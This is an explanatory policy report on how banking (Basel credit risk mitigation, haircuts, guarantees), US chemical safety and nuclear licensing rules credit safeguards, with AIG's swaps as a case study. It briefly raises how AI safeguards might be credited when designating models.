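# Regulatory Credit for Risk Mitigants in Banking, Chemical Safety and Nuclear Licensing, and What It Implies for AI Safeguards

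## What does it mean for a regulator to give credit for a safeguard?

Safety rules often take account of protections that a firm already has. Requirements may be lighter for a bank with collateral behind a loan, a chemical plant with a containment wall around a tank, or a nuclear plant with a backup cooling pump. Regulators in these fields have spent decades deciding which protections should count, who should check them and how much of their claimed effect to believe. The same questions now arise for the filters, user checks and monitoring that developers put around AI models.

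Banking has the simplest example. Suppose Bank A and Bank B each lend $100 million to the same large company, which has no credit rating. Bank A takes only the company's promise to repay, while Bank B also takes a pledge of $100 million in bonds from other, very highly rated companies, which it may sell if the borrower defaults. Regulators require each bank to back the loan with some capital, which is money that belongs to the bank's owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Under the international standards, Bank A needs at least $8 million of capital and Bank B needs at least $1.6 million.

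The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* to credit risk assigns a risk weight to each kind of borrower, and the weight for an unrated company of this sort is 100%. The *Standardised approach* chapter on credit risk mitigation, in the version due to take effect in November 2028, lets a bank replace the borrower's weight with the collateral's, generally subject to a minimum of 20%. Bonds of the highest grades have a weight of 20% anyway, at least in countries that let banks rely on credit ratings. The bank calculates the capital required by multiplying the loan by the risk weight and then by 8%, the minimum total capital ratio in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*.

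| | Loan ($m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) | Minimum capital ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A: no collateral | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8.0 |
| Bank B: highly rated bonds of other companies | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Bank C: the borrower's own bonds | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8.0 |

Bank C also holds collateral but gets no credit for it, because the collateral is bonds issued by the borrower. If the borrower defaults, the bonds lose most of their value just when the bank needs to sell them, so the Basel Committee does not count them.

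### The vocabulary

Bank B's bonds are a *mitigant*: anything that lowers the chance or size of a loss or accident without removing its source. The company can still default, and Bank B simply expects to lose less if it does. The $6.4 million that Bank B saves is *regulatory credit*, a reduction in what a rule requires that a firm earns by having a mitigant in place. (Credit in this sense has nothing to do with lending.)

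An *eligibility rule* is a condition that a mitigant must meet to earn any regulatory credit. Bank C's bonds fail one such rule. Bank B's bonds must meet several others: the pledge must last at least as long as the loan, the bank must revalue the bonds at least every six months, and its claim on them must be enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction.

A mitigant that passes may still count for less than its apparent worth. A *haircut* is a prescribed cut in a mitigant's assumed value or effect. An alternative Basel Committee method sets the standard haircut at 20% for shares in a main stock index, 30% for other listed shares and zero for cash in the same currency. Main-index shares with a market value of $100 million therefore count as $80 million, because their price may fall before the bank can sell them.

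The remaining distinction is when the regulator counts mitigants. Suppose two chemical sites store the same amount of the same toxic liquid, but only one has a dike, a low wall around the tank that would hold a spill. *Gross classification* sorts sites by their hazard before counting mitigants, so both sites land in the same *tier*, a class of sites that share one set of duties. *Net classification* counts the dike first, so the two sites may land in different tiers. A regulator that uses gross classification can still count the dike later, for instance when it judges whether the operator has done enough.

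### The regimes

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes minimum standards for internationally active banks. According to the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into national law and may go beyond them. The standards govern a bank's capital, which is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that without risk weights, a bank would need the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one that pays better, which would encourage it to choose the risky one. In the United States the weight is 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most first mortgages and 100% for most loans to companies.

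The European Union's Seveso Directive covers major chemical accidents. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above listed quantities. It divides these sites into a lower and an upper tier, with stricter duties for the upper tier. Because the quantity held determines the tier, this is a case of gross classification.

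The American counterpart is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, under the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) created it to cover any site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process, including refineries, water treatment works, cold stores and fertilizer dealers. The operator must assess the hazard, run a prevention program, prepare for emergencies and file a plan with EPA. The duties come in three tiers, Programs 1, 2 and 3, of which Program 1 is the lightest. EPA added requirements in 2017, withdrew some in 2019 and restored many of them in 2024. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would loosen the program again. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*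 (2026) anticipated a final rule before the end of the year.

A nuclear reactor's license rests on a written safety analysis. The applicant works through a list of accidents, such as a large cooling pipe breaking, and calculates that the plant's safety systems would keep fuel damage and radiation doses within set limits. Nuclear engineers "take credit" for a pump or a valve when the calculation assumes that it works. Rules limit this credit. Under the single-failure criterion, for example, a safety system must still do its job if any one component is assumed to fail. Regulators also use probabilistic risk assessment, which models accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur.

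AI safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing or enabling harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, vet users and monitor for misuse. These are all mitigants, because the ability to do harm stays in the model. How regulators should treat them is in question because some laws now place extra duties on certain models by *designation*, the legal decision that puts a model in a tier. Suppose a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a classifier blocks nearly every request for such help. Gross classification is based on what the model can do and net classification on what a user can get out of it, so the two may give opposite answers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from the model's capabilities. That starting point is open to question, and regulators have far less experience with AI safeguards than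 with collateral or dikes.

### Four places where credit can enter

A rule can give credit for a safeguard in the choice of tier, the size of a requirement, the accident scenarios that a firm must analyze, and the frequency of inspections.

Credit for a dike can move a chemical process into a less demanding tier. To qualify for Program 1, a process must have had no accident with certain offsite consequences in the past five years, and its worst-case release must not reach any place where members of the public might be. For a toxic liquid, EPA tells the operator to assume that the whole tank spills at once and spreads into a pool one centimeter deep, which then evaporates. A dike that confines the spill to a smaller area slows the evaporation. The harmful part of the cloud then travels less far and may no longer reach the nearest houses. If it doesn't, the process moves into Program 1, and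 the operator does not have to meet EPA's accident-prevention requirements on training, maintenance, hazard reviews and compliance audits. EPA counts the dike because it is *passive mitigation*, equipment that works without human, mechanical or other energy input.

Bank B's credit reduces the size of a requirement. All the banks in the example face the same 8% ratio, and only the amount of capital they must hold differs. This kind of credit can also be partial. If Bank B's bonds covered half of the loan, it would need $4.8 million of capital and get half of the relief. A chemical process, by contrast, is either in Program 1 or outside it.

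Credit can also replace one accident scenario with another. The worst case normally starts with the failure of the largest vessel or pipe. EPA accepted, however, that burying a tank deeply enough prevents or mitigates a catastrophic failure. The operator of such a tank should instead consider a break in its connecting pipes, which will often be a smaller accident.

In inspections, the credit may go to a firm's record rather than to a piece of equipment. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary program that recognizes workplaces with good safety management. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR's *Audits*, a site that the program ranks as Star or Merit is exempt from audits based on the accident history of its industry or on random selection. According to EPA's *Are OSHA Voluntary Protection Program facilities exempt from audits?*, an agency may still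 pick the site on other grounds, although EPA expects such sites to be a low priority unless they have a serious accident. The site's duties stay the same, but an outsider is less likely to check whether it meets them.

### The basic trade-off

The main argument for credit is that it gives operators an incentive to install safeguards. If a dike doesn't reduce what the rule requires, the operator pays the full cost and gains only the private benefit of a smaller spill. EPA counted passive mitigation partly because it wanted operators to install more of it. Credit also saves effort. EPA reasoned that when even a pessimistic worst case cannot reach the public, further prevention measures would not benefit the public.

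A mistaken credit removes a requirement that was needed. Suppose the borrower in the example defaults, and Bank B then discovers that its pledge is legally void. Each bank recovers $95 million from the borrower and loses $5 million. Bank A has $8 million of capital behind the loan and absorbs the loss. Bank B has only $1.6 million, and has to take the other $3.4 million from capital that supports its other loans. Bank B took more precautions than Bank A but ended up more fragile, only because the rule let it hold less capital on the strength of the pledge.

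Something similar happened on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the securities then suffered unexpectedly large losses. The error was in the weights for the securities themselves rather than in the treatment of collateral, so this is not a pure case of mistaken credit, but the mechanism is close. The weights understated the risk of these securities and also encouraged banks to hold them.

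One remedy is to limit the combined effect of all credit. Bank regulators do this with a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so it treats Bank A and Bank B identically. But where the leverage ratio is stricter than the risk-weighted requirement, which the Congressional Research Service reports is increasingly common, extra collateral no longer lowers the capital a bank needs, so the bank has less incentive to take it.

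Another remedy would be to judge every mitigant on its merits, site by site. EPA considered a similar approach in 1996, when many companies asked it to assign tiers by the particular risk of each site. Delaware had tried a simple version with fewer than 100 sites. Smaller operators could not apply the method and relied on state officials to do it for them, and Delaware advised against a national scheme. EPA expected about 66,000 sites. It settled for cruder categories, which give credit in the worst-case analysis for a dike but not for an automatic shutoff valve. Equipment like the valve can fail, and EPA thought that counting it when assigning tiers would require a detailed review by the operator and oversight by the agency. As a result, even shutoff valves that are presumably very reliable get no credit in that analysis.

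The conditions for credit can cause harm. EPA first proposed to exclude a process from Program 1 if a recent release had led to an evacuation or an order to stay indoors. It dropped the idea because operators might avoid reporting releases, and operators and local officials might take more risks during an accident to protect the site's eligibility.

Tier-level credit carries a further risk because it removes many duties at once. A Program 1 process is exempt from maintenance and audit requirements that might have revealed a crumbling dike. EPA partly addressed this by requiring the operator to submit fresh worst-case data with each new plan, normally every five years, and to certify that no disqualifying accident has occurred. EPA described the accident record as a reality check on whether passive mitigation works as intended, but it is probably a weak one. Elsewhere in the same document,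 EPA rejected using a site's own record to choose between Programs 2 and 3, observing that serious accidents are so rare that even ten years without one may not indicate safe operation.

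## How do collateral and guarantees lower a bank's capital requirement?

EPA settled for crude categories because reviewing every safeguard closely would have taken too much work. Bank regulators rely more on measurement. The Basel Committee's chapter on credit risk mitigation (CRE22) lists the mitigants that count and sets a haircut for each kind of collateral. The current version took effect on January 1, 2023. The version for November 2028 adds a technical amendment on hedging but does not change the haircuts or holding periods. Both versions cover loans whose risk weights come from the Committee's tables rather than from a bank's internal model.

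### Conditions for any relief

Bank B's claim on its collateral had to be enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction. The Basel Committee leaves the legal review to the bank, which must repeat it as often as necessary. CRE22 does not require a supervisor to approve each pledge, but a supervisor can check afterwards. The *Credit risk mitigation (CRR) part* (2026) from Jersey's financial regulator, the Jersey FSC, requires a bank to be able to produce on request the independent written legal opinion it relied on.

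The bank must also have the right to seize or sell the collateral promptly when the borrower defaults, and procedures for doing so. If a custodian holds the securities, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that the custodian keeps them separate from its own assets.

A bank that doesn't meet a separate disclosure standard on its use of mitigants gets no capital relief, however good its collateral.

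The Committee also forbids double counting. A bond may carry a high rating because a strong company guarantees it. If the bank uses that rating to choose the risk weight, the guarantee has already lowered the capital requirement, and the bank cannot count it again. When a loan has both collateral and a guarantee, the bank must split the loan into the part covered by each and calculate the requirement for each part separately.

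Bank C's collateral failed the next condition. A mitigant must not have a "material positive correlation" with the borrower's credit quality, and a borrower's own bonds plainly do. In its 2019 text the Basel Committee stated this rule in the section on collateral. The current text has it among the general requirements, where it also covers guarantees. CRE22 sets no threshold for "material," so banks have to judge the less obvious cases, such as shares in the borrower's main supplier. (AIG and the bond insurers, which sold protection on mortgage securities before 2008, are the best-known failures of this kind.)

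Mitigants can create new risks. A bank that relies on collateral has to value it, store it and sell it, perhaps in a falling market, and the Basel Committee lets supervisors demand extra capital from a bank that handles these tasks badly. The Jersey FSC also requires a bank to keep assessing the borrower in full even when it has protection. That seems sensible, since a lender with good collateral has less reason to care whether the borrower can pay.

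A loan with a mitigant can never have a higher capital requirement than an identical loan without one, so a bank has no regulatory reason to turn down protection.

### Which collateral counts

Eligible collateral consists almost entirely of assets that a bank can price daily and sell quickly. It includes cash on deposit with the lender, gold, shares in a main stock index, and funds that invest only in eligible assets and publish a daily price. Government bonds qualify with a rating of at least BB–, and company and bank bonds with a rating of at least BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating. Unrated bank bonds can qualify only if they trade on a recognized exchange and the supervisor is confident that the bank could find a buyer.

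Some countries do not let banks rely on rating agencies, so the bank itself decides whether a company is investment grade, meaning that the company could meet its commitments whatever the state of the economy. Because the bank's decision has no outside opinion behind it, the Committee gives every investment-grade company bond the haircut that the ratings-based table applies to the weaker grades. A seven-year bond of the highest quality is therefore counted at 12% below its value instead of 6%.

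The Basel Committee gives no credit for resecuritizations as collateral, whatever their credit rating. A resecuritization is a security backed by slices of other securitizations, which are pools of loans cut into slices. Ordinary securitizations are eligible, generally with a much larger haircut than a company bond of the same rating and maturity.

Factories and unpaid invoices are not on the list either. The December 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* let banks that used internal ratings get some credit for them, but on strict terms. A bank normally had to assume that it would lose 45% of a defaulted senior loan. To use 35% for the whole loan, it needed real estate worth at least 140% of the loan. On a $100 million loan, a $140 million building reduced the assumed loss only from $45 million to $35 million, and a building worth less than $30 million did not reduce it at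 all.

### Guarantees and credit derivatives

A guarantee is a promise by another firm to pay if the borrower does not. A credit derivative is a similar contract in which the bank pays a fee to a protection seller, who compensates the bank after a default or another agreed event. In both cases, the bank replaces the borrower's risk weight with that of the guarantor or protection seller for the covered part of the loan. If a firm with a 20% risk weight guarantees the whole $100 million loan from the first section's example, the minimum capital falls from $8 million to $1.6 million, the same as for Bank B.

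Substitution, which treats a guaranteed loan as a loan to the guarantor, is cautious because the bank loses money only if the borrower and the guarantor both fail. Suppose the borrower has a 1% chance of failing this year, the guarantor has a 0.1% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.001%, but the bank must use 0.1%. The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's internal-ratings rules gave some banks extra credit for this "double default" effect, but only for certain protection sellers and under additional conditions. Independence is a strong assumption, and the extra credit is least justified when the borrower and guarantor are likely to fail together.

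The Basel Committee sets these tests for a guarantee:

- It must be direct, so that the bank has a claim on the guarantor itself.
- It must be explicit about which loans it covers, so that nobody can dispute the extent of the cover.
- It must be irrevocable, unless the bank fails to pay for it. The guarantor may not cancel it, shorten it, or charge more because the borrower has weakened.
- It must be unconditional. No clause outside the bank's control may release the guarantor from paying promptly.

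The bank must also be able to collect from the guarantor without suing the borrower first. If collecting took years of litigation, the bank could fail before it received the money.

With credit derivatives, someone also has to decide whether a default has happened. The protection seller is not allowed to decide alone, because it would save money by finding no default. The derivatives industry later gave the decision to standing panels called Determinations Committees. The Basel Committee accepted this arrangement because the panels are independent of the seller and the protection buyer can ask them for a ruling.

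The contract must name the events that trigger payment, including failure to pay, bankruptcy and, in most cases, restructuring, where lenders forgive or postpone part of the debt at a loss. If the contract leaves out restructuring but passes the other tests, the bank may count only 60% of the protection. For a $100 million loan with $100 million of such protection from a seller with a 20% weight, $60 million of the loan gets the 20% weight and $40 million keeps the borrower's 100%. The capital requirement is $4.16 million, compared with $1.6 million for complete protection and $8 million for none. CRE22 does not explain how the 60% was derived. The reduction does not apply if the borrower is a company that needs a unanimous vote of its creditors to change the main terms of its debt and its country has a well-established bankruptcy code, because the company then has less room to restructure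 outside bankruptcy.

Other gaps in cover require more capital. Some contracts pay only for losses above a threshold, like an insurance deductible. The bank must give the amount below the threshold a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 8% of 1,250% is 100%, it needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of that amount. A derivative that pays for the first default in a group of loans and then ends earns no credit.

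### The simple approach and its floor

A bank can choose between two methods for collateral, but it must use the same one throughout its ordinary lending. Bank B used the simple approach, which replaces the borrower's risk weight with the collateral's, subject to a 20% floor.

The floor covers some risks that the simple approach does not measure. For example, the Committee cites the floor as the reason the approach makes no deduction when the loan and the collateral are in different currencies.

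The exceptions are for collateral that is very unlikely to lose value. The weight can fall to zero if the collateral is cash on deposit in the same currency as the loan, or government bonds with a 0% weight, provided the bank counts the bonds at 20% below their market value. The weight is 10% for certain repos. In a repo, one party sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back later, so the other party is in effect making a loan against them. The two sides must generally revalue these repos daily and top up any shortfall, and both the loan and the collateral must be cash or the safest government securities. If the other party is a "core market participant," such as a central bank or another bank, the supervisor may allow a weight of zero.

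### The comprehensive approach

The comprehensive approach leaves the borrower's risk weight alone and reduces the size of the loan that the weight applies to. The formula is:

E* = max(0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx))

E is the current value of what the bank has lent, C is the current value of the collateral, and E* is the amount that still counts as exposed. Hc is the haircut on the collateral, and Hfx is an extra haircut of 8% when the loan and collateral are in different currencies. The haircut He applies when the bank has lent securities, because they might rise in price before the bank gets them back, and is zero for a cash loan.

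A bond's haircut depends on its issuer, rating and remaining maturity. The percentages below assume that the bank revalues the collateral daily, can demand more if its value drops, and needs 10 business days to sell it after a default.

| Rating | Time to maturity | Government bonds | Bonds of companies and other issuers | Securitizations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA to AA– | Up to 1 year | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
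| | 1 to 3 years | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| | 3 to 5 years | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| | 5 to 10 years | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| | Over 10 years | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| A+ to BBB– | Up to 1 year | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| | 1 to 3 years | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| | 3 to 5 years | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| | 5 to 10 years | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| | Over 10 years | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| BB+ to BB– | Any | 15% | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The minimum holding period, the time over which the collateral might lose value before the bank can sell it, depends on the type of transaction. It is five business days for repos, 10 for other capital-market transactions such as margin lending, and 20 for ordinary secured loans. Secured loans have the longest period because their contracts generally do not let the bank call for more collateral when prices fall.

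The bank then adjusts the haircut for the holding period and for how often it revalues the collateral:

H = H10 × √((NR + TM − 1) / 10)

H10 is the 10-day haircut from the table, TM is the minimum holding period, and NR is the number of business days between revaluations. The formula uses a square root because, if each day's price change is independent of the last, the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of the number of days. Doubling the period therefore raises the haircut by about 41%. In a crisis, one day's fall often leads to another, so the formula may understate the risk.

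### A worked example

Suppose a bank lends $100 million in cash to a company with a 100% risk weight. The company pledges an A-rated seven-year bond issued by another company and worth $100 million, which the bank revalues daily. The table gives a haircut of 12%. For a secured loan with daily revaluation, the bank multiplies the haircut by √(20/10), or 1.41, and gets 17.0%. The bond therefore counts as $83.0 million, the remaining exposure is $17.0 million, and the minimum capital at 8% is $1.36 million instead of $8 million.

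The bank holds capital equal to 8% of the $17 million allowed for a fall in the bond's price, because the formula treats that amount as an ordinary unsecured loan to the same borrower. If the company defaulted and paid nothing, and the bond had fallen by the full 17%, the bank would lose about 12 times the capital it held against the loan. The rules rely on this being rare and on the bank's other loans not failing at the same time.

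If the bond is in a different currency, the bank adds the 8% currency haircut, which brings the total to 20%, and scales that total in the same way. The combined haircut is then 28.3%, and the capital requirement is $2.26 million.

Time can run out on a mitigant too. If the loan lasts five years and the pledge only two, the bank would have no protection for the last three. The bank first applies the haircuts, which leaves a protected amount P, and then reduces it:

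Pa = P × (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

T is the remaining life of the loan in years, up to a maximum of five, and t is the remaining life of the protection. Here the fraction is 1.75/4.75, or 37%, which reduces the protection from $83.0 million to $30.6 million and raises the capital requirement to $5.55 million. Protection that ends before the loan gets no credit if it originally ran for less than a year or has less than three months left. The bank must also assume the longest possible life for the loan and the shortest for the protection. For instance, if the seller can end the protection early, the bank can count it only up to the first date when that could happen.

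| Collateral for the $100 million loan | Collateral counts as ($m) | Minimum capital ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 8.00 |
| The A-rated bond, revalued daily | 83.0 | 1.36 |
| Revalued weekly | 81.4 | 1.49 |
| Revalued every six months (about 125 business days) | 54.5 | 3.64 |
| Revalued daily, in another currency | 71.7 | 2.26 |
| Revalued daily, pledge ends after two of the loan's five years | 30.6 | 5.55 |

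The third and fourth rows show how more frequent monitoring lowers the capital requirement. The bond is the same in both, but the bank that checks it twice a year needs almost three times as much capital as the one that checks it daily. This is milder than an eligibility rule, and it gives a bank that already qualifies for some credit a reason to improve.

The capital requirement depends on the method too. If Bank B's highly rated bonds also had seven years to run, the comprehensive approach would give a scaled haircut of 8.5% and a requirement of $0.68 million, compared with $1.6 million under the simple approach.

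### When a transaction has gone badly before

The holding period also depends on the bank's history of disputes over collateral. When collateral falls in value, a bank with the right to demand more does so through a margin call. If the other party disputes the call, the bank may have too little protection until they settle. A bank that has had more than two long disputes over the same group of trades in the past two quarters must double the minimum holding period for the next two quarters. A dispute counts as long if it outlasts the time the bank expected to need to close out the trades. For a $100 million margin loan against the same A-rated bond, doubling the period from 10 days to 20 would raise the capital requirement from $0.96 million to $1.36 million.

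Even without a dispute, the Basel Committee requires a period of at least 20 days for a group of more than 5,000 trades, or one that involves illiquid collateral. The bank must judge liquidity under stressed market conditions, when a bond that sells easily today may have no buyers.

A separate chapter, the Basel Committee's *Minimum haircut floors for securities financing transactions*, covers the margin that a bank actually demands. It applies to certain loans against securities other than government bonds, made to borrowers without the usual prudential regulator, such as many hedge funds. If a bank lends $100 million to such a firm against a 12-year company bond, it must take at least $104 million of bonds. If it takes only $101 million, the whole loan counts as unsecured. If the borrower has a 100% risk weight, the bond is rated A and margin calls are daily, taking the other $3 million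 of bonds cuts the capital requirement from $8 million to about $0.86 million. This drop gives the bank a strong incentive to reach the floor but little reason to exceed it.

### Why banks lost much of the right to use their own estimates

Until the 2017 reforms took effect, the Basel Committee's 2019 text let a bank that met its supervisor's criteria replace the Committee's haircuts with ones calculated from its own estimates of price volatility. For repos, the bank could instead use a value-at-risk model, which estimates statistically how much it might lose over a given period. A bank that chose its own haircuts had to use them for every type of instrument except immaterial holdings, so that it could not use them only where they were lower than the Committee's.

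Under the current text, a bank that uses the comprehensive approach must take its haircuts from the Committee's tables. With approval, a bank may still use an internal model to measure its exposure in derivatives and similar trades, and the Jersey FSC still allows a value-at-risk method for securities financing.

The haircuts were a small part of a larger retreat from internal models. Many big banks used these models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites studies that found banks' risk-weighted assets varied more widely than differences in actual risk could explain. Banks had an incentive to produce low risk weights. The Committee also concluded that nobody could build a reliable model for some assets, including loans to borrowers that rarely default. At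 the height of the financial crisis, according to the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many investors and other stakeholders lost faith in the ratios that banks reported.

The reforms stopped banks from using the advanced version of internal ratings for loans to other banks and to companies in groups with revenues above €500 million, and from using any internal ratings for shares. Banks could keep using advanced models for loans to households and smaller companies. This division fits the Committee's reasoning, because a bank sees far more defaults among credit card customers than among multinational companies and can test its estimates against them. Where banks could still use models, the Committee set minimum values for the probability of default and other inputs.

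It also set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardized approaches would give. If the standardized figure is $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. The CRE22 haircuts feed into the standardized figure, so they limit the relief even for a bank that mostly uses models.

The main objection to these limits is that they make risk measurement less accurate. The Basel Committee accepted part of this objection, agreeing that internal models should in principle measure risk better than a regulator's table. A bank with good data on an unusually stable bond must now apply the same 12% as every other bank. It then holds more capital than the risk warrants and may lend less or charge more.

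US regulators proposed their version of the reforms in 2023. *Capital recalibration*, an analysis by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, reports that the regulators paused it after significant industry opposition and then wrote a proposal with a milder overall effect on capital. The industry opposed the package as a whole, so its opposition is weak evidence about the merits of limiting models.

Fixed haircuts can also be gamed. All seven-year company bonds rated from A+ to BBB– get the same 12% haircut, so borrowers have a reason to pledge the weakest bonds in the band, and the bank loses no regulatory credit by accepting them. But a supervisor can see which bonds a bank holds more easily than it can find an overly optimistic assumption in a model, which is probably the best argument for fixed haircuts.

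### Where the rules apply in late 2026

The EU has put the final Basel standards into law. The European Parliament (2024) described this as the end of a decade of reform in the text it approved that April, and called for a broad review of the rules for banks. *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*, by the operational risk industry association ORX, also lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland as having implemented the framework.

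Most of Britain's Basel 3.1 rules take effect in a few weeks, on January 1, 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published the final rules in January 2026 as *PS1/26* (2026), which includes a part on credit risk mitigation. The start date is a year later than the PRA had planned, partly because it did not know when the United States would act, according to ORX. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) notes that the rules on internal models for trading follow in 2028.

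On March 19, 2026, the three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) proposed new American capital rules, which are not yet final. The OCC (2026) expected the proposals to reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets now calculate their requirements in two ways, but would move to a single calculation with standardized methods for credit risk (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). A companion proposal, the regulators' *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), covers the standardized approach that other banks use.

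On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The start date is less clear because the March proposal set no deadline for implementation. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to begin.

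## What happens when protection fails together with the loan it covers?

A guarantee is worth little if the same events would ruin both the borrower and the guarantor. CRE22 bans correlated protection but leaves the bank to judge the less obvious cases. Before 2008, many banks bought protection against mortgage losses from firms that could not survive a collapse of the mortgage market.

### Wrong-way risk

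Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a property developer, and a firm with a 20% risk weight guarantees the whole loan. As in the earlier example, the borrower has a 1% chance of failing this year and the guarantor has a 0.1% chance. That example assumed the two firms were independent, but this guarantor has also guaranteed loans to hundreds of other developers. A property slump that ruined the borrower would probably bring claims from many banks at once, and the guarantor's chance of failing might rise to 5%.

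| | Independent guarantor | Guarantor exposed to the same slump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the developer fails | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the guarantor fails, overall | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the guarantor fails if the developer does | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Bank's expected loss, if it recovers nothing | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Minimum capital | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |

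The two guarantors are equally safe overall, because the exposed one is slightly safer when the developer survives. A rating based on the overall chance of failure would therefore be the same for both. The capital requirement is also the same, but the expected loss is 50 times as high with the exposed guarantor.

For a single loan, substitution is cautious enough to cover joint failure, because the chance that both firms fail cannot be higher than the guarantor's 0.1%. The regulatory credit becomes dangerous if that 0.1% is too low or if the bank relies on one guarantor for many loans. With 50 such loans backed by the same guarantor, the bank would need $80 million of capital, but it could lose up to $1 billion if a slump ruined the guarantor and ten of the developers.

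*Wrong-way risk* is the risk that a mitigant weakens when the loss it covers becomes more likely. The regulatory definitions come from the rules on derivatives, where the amount the other party (the counterparty) owes the bank changes with market prices. In the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology*, *general* wrong-way risk arises when counterparties' probability of default is positively correlated with general market risk factors. *Specific* wrong-way risk arises when the bank's exposure to one counterparty is positively correlated with that counterparty's probability of default because of the nature of the transactions between them. The EU's definitions, in *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk*, are almost identical.

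The guarantor in the table mainly poses general wrong-way risk, because falling property prices weaken it and also increase the claims on it. If the guarantor were the developer's parent company, it would pose specific wrong-way risk.

### AIG's capital-relief swaps

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organization, with more than $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, credit derivatives that pay out if a borrower or security defaults. One set of these swaps gave banks capital relief, and a much smaller set covered mortgage securities. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) gives the fullest official account.

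The capital-relief swaps covered $379 billion at the end of 2007, about 72% of the subsidiary's credit default swaps. The buyers were largely European banks, which generally followed Basel I, the 1988 standards. Under Basel I, a $1 billion pool of corporate loans required $80 million of capital. A bank could keep the first $80 million of losses and buy protection from AIG on the other $920 million. Because AIG sold these swaps through Banque AIG, a French-regulated bank, the protected $920 million received the 20% risk weight for claims on banks, and its capital requirement fell from $73.6 million to $14.7 million.

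The low weight reflected the seller's legal form. Banque AIG passed the risk on to AIG Financial Products through matching contracts, so the protection depended on AIG's own ability to pay. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after its rescue, called the deals a "balance sheet rental."

The swaps AIG sold for capital relief caused almost none of its losses. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the subsidiary's other credit default swaps produced 99% of its unrealized losses in 2007 and 2008. When the government stepped in, AIG had posted less than $500 million of collateral to the buyers of the capital-relief swaps.

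But the buyers would have lost their regulatory credit if AIG had gone bankrupt, even if every borrower had kept paying. A list from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dated October 1, 2008, showed about $250 billion of these swaps, which saved the banks an estimated $16 billion of capital. Without them, Danske Bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets would have fallen from 10.0% to 8.8%. Banks in this position might have had to raise capital or sell assets during a panic, unless their regulators had given them time.

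### AIG's swaps on mortgage securities

The swaps that brought AIG down covered collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which here were securities backed by mortgage securities and other debt. At the end of September 2008, the swaps covered $72 billion of CDOs, of which about $55 billion had some exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Only 125 of the subsidiary's roughly 44,000 contracts drove its losses.

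AIG decided in December 2005 to stop selling protection on subprime CDOs because it thought lending standards had deteriorated. But it kept the swaps it had already sold and hedged very few of them. Some of the CDOs got riskier, because their managers could replace older securities with newer and weaker ones. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, the head of the AIG subsidiary that sold the swaps, told investors it was hard to see any realistic scenario in which AIG would lose even $1 on them.

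AIG did not record a loss from an actual default until the last quarter of 2008, after the government had rescued it, and that loss was only $15 million. The contracts required AIG to post collateral well before any default, in amounts that depended on the market value of the CDOs, their ratings and AIG's own rating. AIG's model did not include this requirement. As the CDOs lost value, the swap buyers demanded cash. These demands put pressure on AIG's rating, and each downgrade led to further demands. By the end of September 2008, AIG had posted about $32 billion, or 44% of the amount that the swaps covered.

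AIG was also losing cash through its securities lending business, which lent out its life insurers' bonds and took cash as collateral. Other firms usually keep such cash in safe, short-term assets, but AIG had put much of it into mortgage securities. Between September 12 and September 30, the bond borrowers asked for about $24 billion back. AIG had insured other firms against a mortgage collapse while investing heavily in mortgages itself.

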